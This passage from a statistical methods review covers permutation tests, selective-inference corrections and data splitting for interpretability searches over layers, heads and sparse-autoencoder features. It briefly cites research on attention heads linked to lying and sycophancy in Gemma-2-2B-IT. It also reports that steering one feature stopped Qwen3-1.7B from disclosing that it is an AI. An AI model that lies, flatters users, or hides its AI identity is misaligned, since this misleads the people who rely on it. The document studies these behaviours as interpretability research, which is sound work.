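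The three-block rule gave false positives in 12% to 17% of the shuffled datasets, and a five-block rule in 4% to 7%. Three chance successes in a row would be very rare if blocks were independent, but their scores are correlated. Shuffling the labels separately at each block would have destroyed the correlation that causes these false runs. On the real labels, the score exceeded the threshold at every block, so the test confirmed that the information was there but could not show where it first appeared.

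Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, applied the method to a search over pairs of layers. Researchers often measure how similar two networks are by comparing every layer of one with every layer of the other and reporting the highest similarity:

$$T = \max_{\ell,\ell'} S_{\ell,\ell'}.$$

For an image model and a language model, the inputs are matched images and captions. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the matching, applied the same shuffle to every layer of one model, and recomputed the maximum. The exchangeability assumption is that every matching of images to captions is equally likely if the two models' activations are unrelated.

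They first tested the method on pairs of artificial networks with unrelated random activations. The highest raw similarity rose as the number of layers increased from 2 to 128. The highest score still rose when they calibrated each layer pair separately before taking the maximum, but not when they calibrated the maximum itself.

They then compared 204 pairs of real models on 1,024 images with captions. Earlier work had found that more capable language models are more similar to image models. When similarity was measured by the overall geometry of the activations, calibration cut its correlation with capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by whether the models agree on which inputs are nearest neighbors. Calibration also removes a bias that grows with network width, so the search over layers explains only part of the drop.

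Searches for attention heads can have many more steps. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M, a language model with 384 heads, prompts with either 50 or 150 copies of the letter B among 200 symbols. They measured how the count changed the model's preference between two answer words, then searched for the heads responsible. They ranked all the heads by estimated contribution, intervened on the top 192 one at a time, kept 48, and built a set of up to 12 by adding one head at a time.

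Li and colleagues built the null distribution by taking matched pairs of high-count and low-count prompts, swapping the two labels in each pair with probability one half, and rerunning every step of the search. This assumes that, under the null hypothesis, each prompt in a pair is equally likely to carry either label. None of 99 such runs matched the real result, which gives $p = 0.01$, the lowest value possible with 99 runs. They could test only one of their four ways of ordering the symbols, because the other three allow just one prompt for each count, and copies of one pair provide no independent labels to swap.

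### Random and matched controls

Many studies keep the original labels and compare the chosen heads with randomly drawn ones. This tests a different null hypothesis, that the search does no better than choosing heads at random.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) studied the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on a copying task. The model reads four words, then the first three again, and should continue with the fourth. Huang set each head to zero in turn and measured how much the log-probability of the correct word fell, using 100 examples to choose heads and another 100 to evaluate them. The heads ranked almost identically on the two sets, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

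On the evaluation data, removing one of the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. For 1,000 random sets of five heads, the average was 0.029. Four of the top five heads are in the first two layers, where any head might matter more, so Huang also drew 1,000 sets that had as many heads in each layer as the top five but included none of them. These averaged 0.051, and no set of either kind reached 0.412.

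Huang chose the heads on separate data, so these controls do not need to repeat the search. But their p-value of 0.001 adds little information beyond the rank correlation. If heads keep nearly the same order on new examples, the top five will beat almost any random five, even if all the effects are tiny. The size of the gap between the top five and the random fives is more informative than the p-value.

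The controls did not settle whether the heads are specific to copying. Huang subtracted each head's effect on simple addition from its effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats for the chosen heads and 0.011 for random ones, with a p-value of 0.078. In a larger run with 500 examples, it fell to 0.056, with a p-value of 0.274. Addition may be a poor comparison task, because GPT-2 small got every addition problem wrong. On DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the same test gave a p-value of 0.001.

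Huang also found an error that could go unnoticed in a study with good controls. An existing program for removing single heads zeroed part of the attention block's output after the block had mixed the heads. The effects it measured had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two methods shared none of their top five heads.

The choice of random control can reverse a conclusion. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) compared 12 methods for finding heads that attend to the relevant part of an image in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text. Each method ranked heads by their attention to that part and kept the top 100. Kadir and Sonntag then forced those heads to attend either to the part of the image with the right answer or to a part with a wrong one, and measured how much the probability of the right answer differed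 between the two cases.

None of the 12 discovered sets of heads did significantly better on this steering test than its 20 controls, which were random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. One discovered set scored 0.148, for example, and its controls averaged 0.147. Across all 12 methods, single random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84, so a researcher who drew only one could have concluded that the discovered heads steer much better than random heads, or much worse. An earlier steering study used only one. When Kadir and Sonntag also matched the controls on how much the heads attend to images, four discovered sets beat all 20 of their controls, although these controls varied just as widely.

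Hiding the image from the heads gave a much clearer result. For two of the discovered sets, it lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12, while the average effect for 250 layer-matched random sets was close to zero. The difference was 17 to 19 times the standard deviation of the random sets' effects. The number of random sets also matters, because with only 20 the lowest possible p-value is 0.048, which is too high to remain significant after correcting for testing 12 methods.

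Matching by layer also matters when researchers compare two searches. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) examines whether the heads most important for lying are also the most important for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In Gemma-2-2B-IT, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same. If important heads for any task cluster in certain layers, two unrelated tasks will share more heads than a shuffle across the whole network would suggest. Shuffling heads only within their own layers preserves this clustering, and the overlap was still significant under that test in all eight models, with p-values below 0.0001.

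### Controlling the share of false discoveries

A test on the maximum concerns the best site, but a researcher who wants a list of SAE features may accept a few mistakes if most of the list is right. The false discovery rate is the expected fraction of listed features that have no real association.

One way to control it is to give each feature $X_j$ a synthetic counterpart called a knockoff, $\tilde X_j$. The researcher generates the knockoffs without using the labels, in such a way that swapping any features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. A single model then predicts the label from the real features and the knockoffs together. The score of each feature is the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's coefficient:

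$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|.$$

If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, and $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with scores below $-t$ therefore estimates how many useless features score above $t$. Write $n_+(t)$ for the number of features that score $t$ or more, and $n_-(t)$ for the number that score $-t$ or less. For a target rate $q$, the researcher picks the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies

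$$1 + n_-(t) \le q\, n_+(t)$$

and keeps the $n_+(t)$ features that reach it.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this method to Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from movie reviews labeled positive or negative. With a target of 10%, it kept 129 of 512 features. By the formula, at most 11 features can have scored at least as far below zero as the threshold was above it, since $12/129$ is 0.093 and $13/129$ is 0.101. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features encode sentiment and the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

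These percentages apply only to the 512 features with the highest average activation, which Enkhbayar selected from 32,768. The selection did not use the sentiment labels, so it does not by itself bias the test, but it tends to exclude rarely active features. Such features can matter, since the third-highest score in the study belongs to one that was active on only 5% of sentences.

The 10% guarantee depends on knockoffs that imitate the features correctly. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution with the features' estimated covariances. Most SAE features are exactly zero on many inputs, while a normally distributed variable is almost never exactly zero. One could therefore often tell a feature from its knockoff by looking for zeros, which violates the swapping condition. Enkhbayar mentions the normal approximation in the abstract but later writes that the method makes no assumption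 of normality. Simulating labels from a known set of features would show how far the true error rate is from 10%. Even with perfect knockoffs, the 10% would be an average over repeated studies, so this list could contain a higher share of errors.

The method also doesn't show that the other 383 features are noise. It limits false discoveries but not missed ones, and a weak but real feature can easily fall below the threshold. It also tests whether a feature improves the prediction when the model already has all the others, so two features that carry the same information about sentiment both count as useless.

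Enkhbayar also reports that the selected features' average score was 5.4 times the average size of the rejected features' scores, and takes this as evidence of signal. But the method selected features because their scores were high, and picking the highest scores out of pure noise would also produce a large ratio.

### Which null is the right one?

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions because they had not corrected for the number of places they tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from that study and describes similar results in networks with random weights. Correcting for the size of the search removes some of these results. In other cases, a probe on an untrained network does predict the labels, because information in the input words survives a pass through random layers.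 A label-shuffling test would then correctly reject its null hypothesis even though the network has learned nothing.

The paper therefore proposes running the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. In one experiment, probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 movie-review sentences from each layer of BERT, an older language model. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on 100 randomly initialized copies, although the trained model's advantage grew in later layers. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers of the trained model beat the random copies.

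Researchers can also randomize only part of a network. Another experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. Its null models kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and randomized everything after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and the activations after the random layers still explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers explained more than that, which is evidence that they add spatial information to what the embeddings supply.

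The right null depends on the claim. Label shuffling is enough for someone building a detector of false statements, who needs to know whether activations predict the labels. It may not matter to them whether training put the information there. Claiming that a layer has learned to compute something requires comparing it with untrained layers. If the researcher picked the best layer, the comparison should also pick the best layer in every random network.

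Rejecting a null hypothesis cannot show that a site is the only one responsible for a behavior, whichever null is chosen. The paper gives the example of a network with two parts that each copy the input, and an output that is on if either part is on. Keeping either part alone preserves the behavior perfectly. Two researchers could each find a different part, reject every reasonable null hypothesis, and disagree about where the behavior comes from.

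### Effect size and other data

A low p-value does not mean a large effect. With 10,000 positive and 10,000 negative examples, the best of 32 useless, independent layers has an AUROC of about 0.508 on average. A layer with an AUROC of 0.52 would easily pass the test, though it is barely better than guessing.

Subtracting the average null maximum from the winning score does not give the true effect either. Under the null distribution, no site is better than any other. When sites really differ, the search exaggerates the winner's score by less. In Robbani's search, the average null maximum was at least 0.21 for every attribute pair, but the winning score for age and party fell by only 0.11 to 0.15 on held-out data. Estimating the winner's effect requires fresh data or an interval that accounts for the selection.

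A site can also pass the test by a wide margin and respond unexpectedly to an intervention. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, searched about 32,000 features of Qwen3-1.7B for those more active in answers to introspective questions than in recipes and instructions for car repairs. The largest difference in average activation was 31.55. In 200 random regroupings of the answers, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55. The regroupings did not account for 100 answers coming from each prompt, so the null values are probably too low, but the gap is very large.

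One of the top 50 features was most active where the model stated that it was only an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity included such a disclaimer. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added the feature at high strength, none of them did.

The permutation test also reuses the original prompts, so it provides no evidence about other prompts. Li and colleagues took sets of eight heads chosen for one ordering of the symbols and patched them in prompts with another ordering. They scored how closely patching reproduced the effect of the symbol count, where 1 is a perfect match and a negative score is worse than not patching. The scores ranged from −0.84 to 0.89.

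## What do selective-inference corrections do to the reported effect?

Selective-inference methods are meant to estimate the winning site's true effect from the same data used to pick it, which a permutation test does not do. Some methods correct the site's score to account for its selection. Others give every candidate site an interval wide enough that the winner's interval can be trusted whichever site wins.

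### Conditioning on the win

Suppose layer 14 wins a search with a score of $x$, and the runner-up scored $l$. If the researcher had fixed layer 14 in advance, its score would follow a normal distribution around its true effect $\theta$, with standard error $s$. But layer 14 is in the report only because it beat the others. Among searches that it wins against a runner-up at $l$, its score follows the same normal distribution with everything below $l$ cut off. The chance of a score of at least $x$ is then

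$$\Pr(X \ge x \mid X > l) = \frac{1-\Phi\big((x-\theta)/s\big)}{1-\Phi\big((l-\theta)/s\big)}.$$

Neufeld and colleagues explain that the calculation holds the runner-up's score fixed, as well as the winner's identity, because the cutoff would otherwise vary between searches in a way that depends on the other sites' unknown true effects. Holding more fixed than necessary keeps the coverage correct but can widen the interval.

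The estimate is the value of $\theta$ that makes this probability 0.5. Among searches that select layer 14, it is as likely to be too high as too low. The values of $\theta$ that give 0.025 and 0.975 are the ends of a 95% interval, and the value that gives 0.05 is a one-sided 95% lower bound, both with conditional coverage.

The size of the correction depends heavily on how close the runner-up's score is to the winner's. For example, suppose the winning probe has an AUROC of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.03, and errors are independent across layers.

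| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.795 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| 0.79 | 0.745 | 0.53 |
| 0.77 | 0.791 | 0.70 |
| 0.74 | 0.799 | 0.74 |

Without correction, the lower bound would be 0.75 in every row. When the runner-up scores 0.79, correction lowers the bound to 0.53, which is barely better than guessing. If the winner had scored 0.88 against the same runner-up, correction would leave the estimate at 0.880 and lower the bound only from 0.831 to 0.829.

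Near-ties give wide intervals because a narrow win is compatible with very different true effects. If the true AUROC were 0.60, layer 14 would almost never score above 0.79. But when it did, it would usually be only slightly above, and 11% of those scores would be 0.80 or higher, so a test at the 5% level would not reject 0.60. For small gaps $x-l$, the lower bound is roughly $3s^2/(x-l)$ below the winning score, so halving the gap doubles that distance. Neufeld and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Kivaranovic and Leeb that the average length of such intervals is infinite.

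The corrected estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the runner-up's score. Lowering that score from 0.79 to 0.77, a change of less than one standard error, raises the winner's estimate by 0.046, even though nothing about the winner has changed. A corrected estimate of 0.745 for the winner also doesn't show that the runner-up, at 0.79, is the better layer, because the runner-up's score is uncorrected.

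Near-ties are common among adjacent layers, but such layers probably also share much of their noise, which reduces the problem. If all scores have the same standard error and their errors have correlation $r$, the cutoff moves from $l$ to

$$l' = x - \frac{x-l}{1-r}.$$

The derivation of this holds fixed $l - rx$, the part of the runner-up's score that is independent of the winner's, and finds the cutoff, which is the lowest score at which the winner would still have won. With $r = 0.75$, a gap of 0.01 counts as a gap of 0.04. For a winner at 0.80 and a runner-up at 0.79, this raises the corrected estimate from 0.745 to 0.796 and the lower bound from 0.53 to 0.72. The researcher has to know the correlations or estimate them from the scores on individual prompts. If the correlations differ between layers, a distant layer with a lower score may set the cutoff instead of the runner-up.

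### Intervals that cover every candidate

Simultaneous intervals are all correct together in at least 95% of datasets, so the winner's interval is correct at least that often, however the researcher picked the winner. This avoids conditioning on the selection. The Bonferroni method produces such intervals by dividing the 5% error equally among the candidates. With a standard error of 0.03, the interval extends 0.059 on each side of the score for a single site fixed in advance, 0.095 when there are 32 candidate layers, 0.122 for 1,024 heads and 0.140 for 16,384 features.

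Bonferroni intervals are valid whatever the correlations between the errors. A researcher who knows the correlations can instead use the 95th percentile of the largest error among the candidates as the margin. The margin barely changes if the errors are independent, but for 32 layers with a correlation of 0.75 between their errors, it falls from 0.095 to 0.084.

The hybrid method, published by Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey in 2024, combines conditional and simultaneous intervals. It assigns a small part of the 5% error, usually a tenth, to a very wide simultaneous interval. It then applies the conditional correction but considers only true effects inside that interval, so a near-tie can no longer push the lower end of the final interval arbitrarily far down. The table gives two-sided 95% intervals for the two winners above, with 32 independent layers.

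| Method | Coverage | Winner 0.80, runner-up 0.79 | Winner 0.88, runner-up 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Too low after a search | 0.74–0.86 | 0.82–0.94 |
| Conditional | For each possible winner | 0.47–0.85 | 0.82–0.94 |
| Bonferroni | Averaged over searches | 0.71–0.89 | 0.79–0.97 |
| Hybrid | Averaged over searches | 0.69–0.85 | 0.82–0.94 |

The hybrid interval is nearly as short as the ordinary one when the winner is clear, and much shorter than the conditional one in a near-tie. But it guarantees coverage only on average, so it may contain the true effect too rarely when the wrong site wins.

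Bonferroni intervals don't account for how the scores are spread out. If 28 of 32 layers are obviously bad, the choice is among the other four, and an interval that corrects for all 32 is wider than it needs to be. Locally simultaneous inference uses a little of the allowed 5% error to identify the candidates that could plausibly have won, and corrects only for those. The zoom correction, a refinement by Zrnic and Fithian (2024) in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, needs no separate share of the error for this step. It gives clearly inferior candidates such wide margins that they use almost none of the 5%, and divides the rest among the contenders.

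In the version that makes no assumption about correlations, the interval extends below the winning score by the distance $r$ that solves

$$\alpha = \sum_{j} S\!\left(\max\left\{r, \frac{\hat\Delta_j - r}{3}\right\}\right),$$

where $\hat\Delta_j$ is how far candidate $j$ scored below the winner, $S(v)$ is the chance that a score misses its true value by more than $v$, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The distance is shorter than Bonferroni's only if at least one candidate trails the winner by more than four times the Bonferroni margin. For 32 layers with a standard error of 0.03, that is 0.38, the whole distance from 0.88 to chance. The zoom correction would therefore rarely improve the lower bound of a probe search with so little data.

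The zoom correction becomes useful when the scores are precise. If the standard error is 0.01, four layers are close together at the top and 28 layers are 0.15 below the winner, the interval extends 0.025 below the winning score, compared with 0.032 for Bonferroni. Zrnic and Fithian also use the method to list the candidates that might truly be the best, which gives information about regret. On 2024 data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between language models' answers, the list of models that might have the highest win rate had six models with the zoom correction and nine with Bonferroni.

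### Adding noise before choosing

A researcher can also avoid the trouble with near-ties by making the choice slightly random. In the simplest version, the researcher adds independent normal noise $w_k$, with the same standard error $s$, to each score $X_k$ and picks the site with the highest $X_k + w_k$. Because $X_k - w_k$ is independent of $X_k + w_k$, the choice does not bias it, and an ordinary interval around it is valid for whichever site is picked. The standard error of $X_k - w_k$ is $\sqrt2\,s$, which gives a margin of 0.083 when $s = 0.03$, however close the runner-up was.

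Adding less noise improves the choice but widens the interval. If the added noise has a standard deviation of $s/2$, the unbiased quantity becomes $X_k - 4w_k$, and the margin grows to 0.131. The method divides each score's information between choosing and estimating, much like splitting the prompts into two sets.

Randomized conditional inference uses some of the information that this simple version discards. The researcher still chooses from noisy scores, but then works out the distribution of the original score given that noisy choice. Neufeld and colleagues ran simulations in which the choice was how to divide 200 observations into groups. For choices of the same quality, randomized conditional inference gave shorter intervals than splitting the data or adding noise in the simple way. Even a very small amount of noise can make the intervals much shorter than they are under full conditioning.

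Bakshi and colleagues let the researcher say how much of the observed score to risk. When a search keeps one site out of $K$, their method picks site $k$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{X_k}{\tau\sigma}\right), \qquad \tau = \frac{q}{\ln K},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores across sites. The chosen site's score is then at most $q\sigma$ below the highest score on average. Suppose there are 32 layers with $\sigma = 0.067$, and the researcher sets $q = 0.1$. The expected loss is at most 0.007, and a layer that scored 0.01 below the best is only 0.6% as likely to be chosen.

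In a simulated example with normally distributed scores, full conditioning gave intervals about six times as long as Bakshi and colleagues'. The zoom correction's intervals were also longer than theirs, and covered the true effect too rarely for the particular sites selected. Splitting the data gave intervals closer in length to Bakshi and colleagues' but chose noticeably worse sites. With any randomized choice, however, two researchers with the same data can end up with different sites.

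### When each method does best

The effect of a correction depends most on how far the top candidate leads the others. When the lead is large, the ordinary score and interval are nearly correct, and a correction can only add noise. Berman and colleagues found this in simulations of two options with 10 to 50 observations each. When the true difference was at least 0.8 standard deviations of individual outcomes, the uncorrected estimate did best by almost every standard, including bias, mean squared error and coverage.

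When the options were closer, no single method was always best. For equally good options, Berman and colleagues recommend cross-fitting to remove bias. Cross-fitting means choosing on one half of the data, measuring on the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results. For moderate differences, the hybrid method and a method based on empirical likelihood, which does not assume normal data, gave the most reliable coverage.

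Their simulations used two to four options, or up to ten in a version based on data from a testing platform, so the rankings may not carry over to searches of 32 layers or 1,024 heads. Empirical Bayes shrinkage should work better in a larger search. It moves every score toward the average, and moves them further when more of the variance is noise. If 80% of the variance is real and the average layer scores 0.69, a winner at 0.80 shrinks to 0.778, whatever the runner-up scored. Berman and colleagues warn that the real share of the variance is hard to estimate from a few options, and that shrinkage lowers a truly exceptional winner too much. The share is easier to estimate with 32 layers, although correlated errors complicate the calculation.

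Symmetric intervals, such as Bonferroni and locally simultaneous intervals, are centered on the winning score. If 32 independent layers are equally good, that score is on average 2.07 standard errors too high, so the interval has to be wide to reach the true value, and much of its upper half is wasted. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (Perry, Xu and colleagues, 2024) simulates a noisy choice among 100 candidates with no true effect. An interval with a corrected center was shorter on average than the shortest possible symmetric interval, which a researcher could compute only by knowing the true effects.

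The result was different in two problems about choosing variables that predict an outcome. The ideal symmetric interval was the shortest, but no existing method can compute it. The computable symmetric intervals were often much wider than the alternatives. For example, locally simultaneous inference gave wider intervals than the hybrid method.

Zrnic and Fithian give similar advice based on their comparisons. If the scores are roughly normal and their covariance is known, the hybrid method usually gives the shortest intervals, though it becomes too cautious when many candidates are clearly bad. If the correlations are unknown, zoom intervals are never wider than Bonferroni intervals. They suggest using zoom intervals as the first step of the hybrid method to combine the advantages of both.

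Steering experiments often violate the assumption that scores are normally distributed, because each answer either shows the behavior or does not. In Berman and colleagues' simulations with yes-or-no outcomes and small samples, hybrid intervals contained the true value too rarely, while empirical likelihood intervals contained it close to 95% of the time. A steering search with 50 validation prompts and success rates that may reach 98% is likely to have the same problem.

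### Exact tests for neural networks

Researchers have extended conditional inference to some neural networks, mostly image models. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most affected an image classifier's decision. Someone who tests whether the highlighted region differs from its surroundings uses the same image to choose the region and to test it.

*si4onnx* (Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2025) presents software that corrects for this choice. The software also handles segmentation, where a network outlines an object, and anomaly detection, where the region consists of pixels that differ from a network's reconstruction of a normal image. The method treats the image as a true signal plus normal noise with a known covariance. Let $z$ be the difference in average brightness between the region and its surroundings. The software varies $z$, holds everything independent of it fixed, and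 finds all values of $z$ at which the network would still mark exactly the same region. It then compares the observed $z$ with a normal distribution restricted to those values. For the winner of a layer search, these values are all scores above the runner-up's.

In three brain-scan examples, ordinary p-values were small even for healthy brains, while corrected p-values were large for healthy brains and small for those with tumors. These examples illustrate the method but do not measure its error rate. The corrected p-values can be calculated exactly because the networks consist of piecewise linear operations, so the conditions for marking the same region are linear inequalities. The attention and normalization steps in a standard transformer are not piecewise linear, although the same research group has developed a separate method for attention maps.

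The test accounts for noise in the pixels of a single image, but in a search for intervention sites, the noise in a layer's score comes mainly from the sample of prompts. The test's null hypothesis is about the region's brightness, so rejecting it does not show that the network relies on that region, or that intervening on an internal activation would change the output.

*Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference* (Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoSI, a more general tool that could help with searches over layers. AutoSI uses a program's ordinary code to work out the conditions under which the program makes a given selection. Whenever the program compares two numbers, sorts a list or picks a maximum, AutoSI records the range of data that would give the same outcome. It can handle any deterministic program that uses only addition,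 subtraction, multiplication, division and comparisons. One example is a regression method with settings chosen by cross-validation, for which the recorded conditions are polynomial inequalities of degree 12.

AutoSI's demonstrations all involve choosing variables in linear models. It could also handle a rule that picks the layer with the highest average score, if the researcher treated the scores as normally distributed with a known covariance. It could not trace the choice back through the transformer itself, because attention uses exponentials.

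### Intervals for patching in GPT-2

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides intervals for interventions inside a network. The method requires only that each test produce a score between 0 and 1 and that the researcher state which inputs and interventions the average score refers to. It does not need a formula for the selection or a normal distribution.

The main experiment on a language model patched sets of attention heads in GPT-2 Small. The model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Let $g$ be the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Asiaee recorded it on a clean prompt, on a corrupted prompt, and on the corrupted prompt with some heads' activations restored from the clean run. The score is the share of the lost preference that patching recovers,

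$$\Delta = \frac{g_{\text{patched}}-g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{clean}}-g_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 counted as 1.

Researchers often watch such results come in and stop once they look convincing. This makes an ordinary 95% interval invalid, because someone who checks often enough will eventually see a misleading one. Asiaee's intervals hold at every sample size at once, so the researcher may stop at any time. One version uses only the fact that scores lie between 0 and 1. The other is based on an imaginary gambler who bets against a proposed average. If that average is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20, so the interval excludes every average against which the gambler has done so.

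The betting version gives a much smaller margin when the scores vary little. After 2,000 tests, its margin was about 0.005, compared with 0.070 for the simpler version. The table shows how many tests it took to establish, using the betting interval, that average recovery was at least 0.90 or 0.95.

| Heads restored | Average recovery | Tests to establish 0.90 | Tests to establish 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
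| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

With the simpler intervals, only the three largest sets reached 0.90 within 2,000 tests, and none reached 0.95. In Asiaee's 500 simulated runs per setting, the simpler intervals always contained the true average, and the betting intervals did so in 93% to 100% of runs. Asiaee describes this coverage as at or above the nominal level, but 93% would be slightly too low for the 95% intervals in the other experiments.

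These figures apply to a set of heads fixed in advance. For a search, Asiaee recommends Bonferroni, which gives each of $K$ candidates an error of $0.05/K$. The effect of this correction can be modest. In a search over all 144 single heads, the simpler version's margin after 2,000 tests would grow from 0.070 to 0.078. In the betting version, the gambler would have to multiply the money by 2,880 instead of 20, which takes about 2.7 times as many tests if the money grows at a steady rate.

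Searching over sets of heads requires a larger margin. GPT-2 Small has about $10^{18}$ possible sets of 13 heads, and if the search could have returned any of them, the margin would be 0.123. Subtracting that from an average recovery of 0.972 would still leave a lower bound of about 0.85. The margin stays small enough to be useful because it grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates.

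### Fitting a correction to a real search

Conditional methods require a complete record of how the researcher chose the site. This requirement is easy to meet when a program scores 32 layers and keeps the best, but harder to meet for a multi-step search such as Li and colleagues' search for heads, because each step adds conditions that the correction has to include. Neufeld and colleagues note that full conditioning is unlikely to suit a choice made through informal, unrecorded exploration.

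Undocumented choices are less of a problem for simultaneous intervals, which stay valid even if a person picked the site by intuition, as long as the site and its settings were on the list of candidates. The list can also be long, because the margin grows slowly with the number of candidates. Hundia and colleagues' steering search had 110 candidates, for which a Bonferroni margin is 3.51 standard errors. Combining each candidate with three ways to extract activations, five token positions and ten prompt wordings would raise the number to 16,500 but the margin only to 4.67 standard errors. With 50 validation prompts and a standard error of 0.06, the margin would go from 0.21 to 0.28. At that sample size, the normal approximation is unreliable that far into the tails, so an exact method for yes-or-no data would be safer.

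No list can include ideas the researcher had only after seeing the results. Someone who finds weak steering at every layer may rewrite the contrastive prompts, redefine the behavior, or drop it from the paper. As with permutation tests, such changes require new data.

All these methods also need a correct standard error. If a researcher computes it as though related test items were independent, the intervals will be too narrow, even with a careful correction for the search.

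Every guarantee here holds only for the distributions of data and interventions used for selection. In another experiment, Asiaee compared a small image classifier with a compressed copy that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer, and swapped activations in both networks for those from another image. The two networks gave the same answer in 99% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 69% when the chance was 50%.

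## How should data be held out when the site is also chosen from data?

If a researcher sets evaluation data aside before the search, the search can take any form as long as it uses only the selection data. The researcher then measures the chosen site on the evaluation data. This approach doesn't need a list of the sites and settings tried, which most selective-inference corrections require.

### Why an ordinary interval works

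Suppose a researcher scores 32 layers on the selection data, looks at some plots, drops a layer that seems odd, rewords the prompts twice and settles on layer 14. Different selection data might have led to another layer. But the evaluation data had no part in the choice, so measuring layer 14 on them is the same as measuring a layer fixed in advance. An ordinary 95% interval $C$ from independent evaluation data therefore satisfies

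$$\Pr\big(\theta_P(\hat s)\in C \mid \text{selection data}\big) = 0.95.$$

Neufeld and colleagues show that this holds for every selection rule, including informal, unrecorded exploration. This result implies conditional coverage, because an interval that is right 95% of the time for any given selection data is also right 95% of the time for each site that could be selected. As with the corrections, success rates near 100% require an exact method, and the interval covers only the effect on the source distribution.

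Holding data out widens the interval, since its width is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. Measuring on half the prompts makes it $\sqrt2$, or about 1.4, times as wide as an ordinary interval on all of them. A Bonferroni correction on all the prompts makes it 1.6 times as wide for 32 candidates and 2.1 times as wide for 1,024. Splitting the prompts in half therefore gives the narrower interval when there are more than about nine candidates.

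A smaller selection sample also leads to worse choices. In the earlier example of 32 layers with different true AUROCs, halving the selection data raises the average regret from 0.013 to 0.023.

Splitting also discards the information that the selection data still hold about the chosen site's effect. Data carving, another method that Neufeld and colleagues review, uses this information. The researcher chooses a site using one part of the data, then estimates its effect from all the data, conditional on the choice. Data carving is more powerful than splitting, but the researcher again has to describe the selection rule mathematically, and little software exists for the method.

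### Dividing 1,000 prompts

A search usually needs data to fit a probe or steering vector at each site, to choose the site and settings such as steering strength, and to measure the result. Fitting and choosing need separate data because a probe's score on its own training examples is a poor guide to which site is best. With 400 prompts and a few thousand activations per layer, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random, so every layer would score 1.

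Suppose a researcher has 1,000 prompts and uses 400 of them to train a probe at each of 32 layers. The table compares different ways of dividing the other 600. Its figures rest on the same assumptions as before: an AUROC measured on 200 prompts has a standard error of 0.03, true AUROCs vary by 0.06, and errors are independent across layers.

| Prompts for choosing | Prompts for measuring | Average regret | 95% margin of the final estimate |
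|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 550 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 500 | 0.023 | 0.037 |
| 200 | 400 | 0.013 | 0.042 |
| 300 | 300 | 0.009 | 0.048 |
| 500 | 100 | 0.006 | 0.083 |

Using 200 prompts to choose and 400 to measure is a reasonable compromise. If the layers' errors have a correlation of 0.75, choosing on only 100 prompts gives a regret of 0.007 and leaves 500 for measuring.

After choosing the layer, the researcher can retrain its probe on all 600 prompts outside the evaluation set, and the final interval remains valid. Retraining on all 1,000 prompts after the measurement would produce an untested probe. Changing the steering strength after seeing the evaluation result has the same effect, because the evaluation set has then been used for selection.

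### Cross-fitting and nested cross-validation

When data are scarce, cross-fitting lets a researcher use every prompt both to choose a site and to measure one, but never to measure a site that the prompt helped choose. The researcher splits the prompts into two or more parts. With five folds of 200 prompts, the researcher runs the whole search on 800 prompts and measures the winning site on the other 200, repeating this for each fold and averaging the five results.

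In each round, the researcher must still use the same 800 prompts both to fit the probes and to choose among them. Nested cross-validation handles this with an inner loop. The researcher divides the 800 prompts into five inner folds of 160, trains each candidate probe on four folds and scores it on the fifth, then repeats this until every fold has been used once for scoring. The researcher retrains the candidate with the highest average score on all 800 prompts and tests it once on the outer fold.

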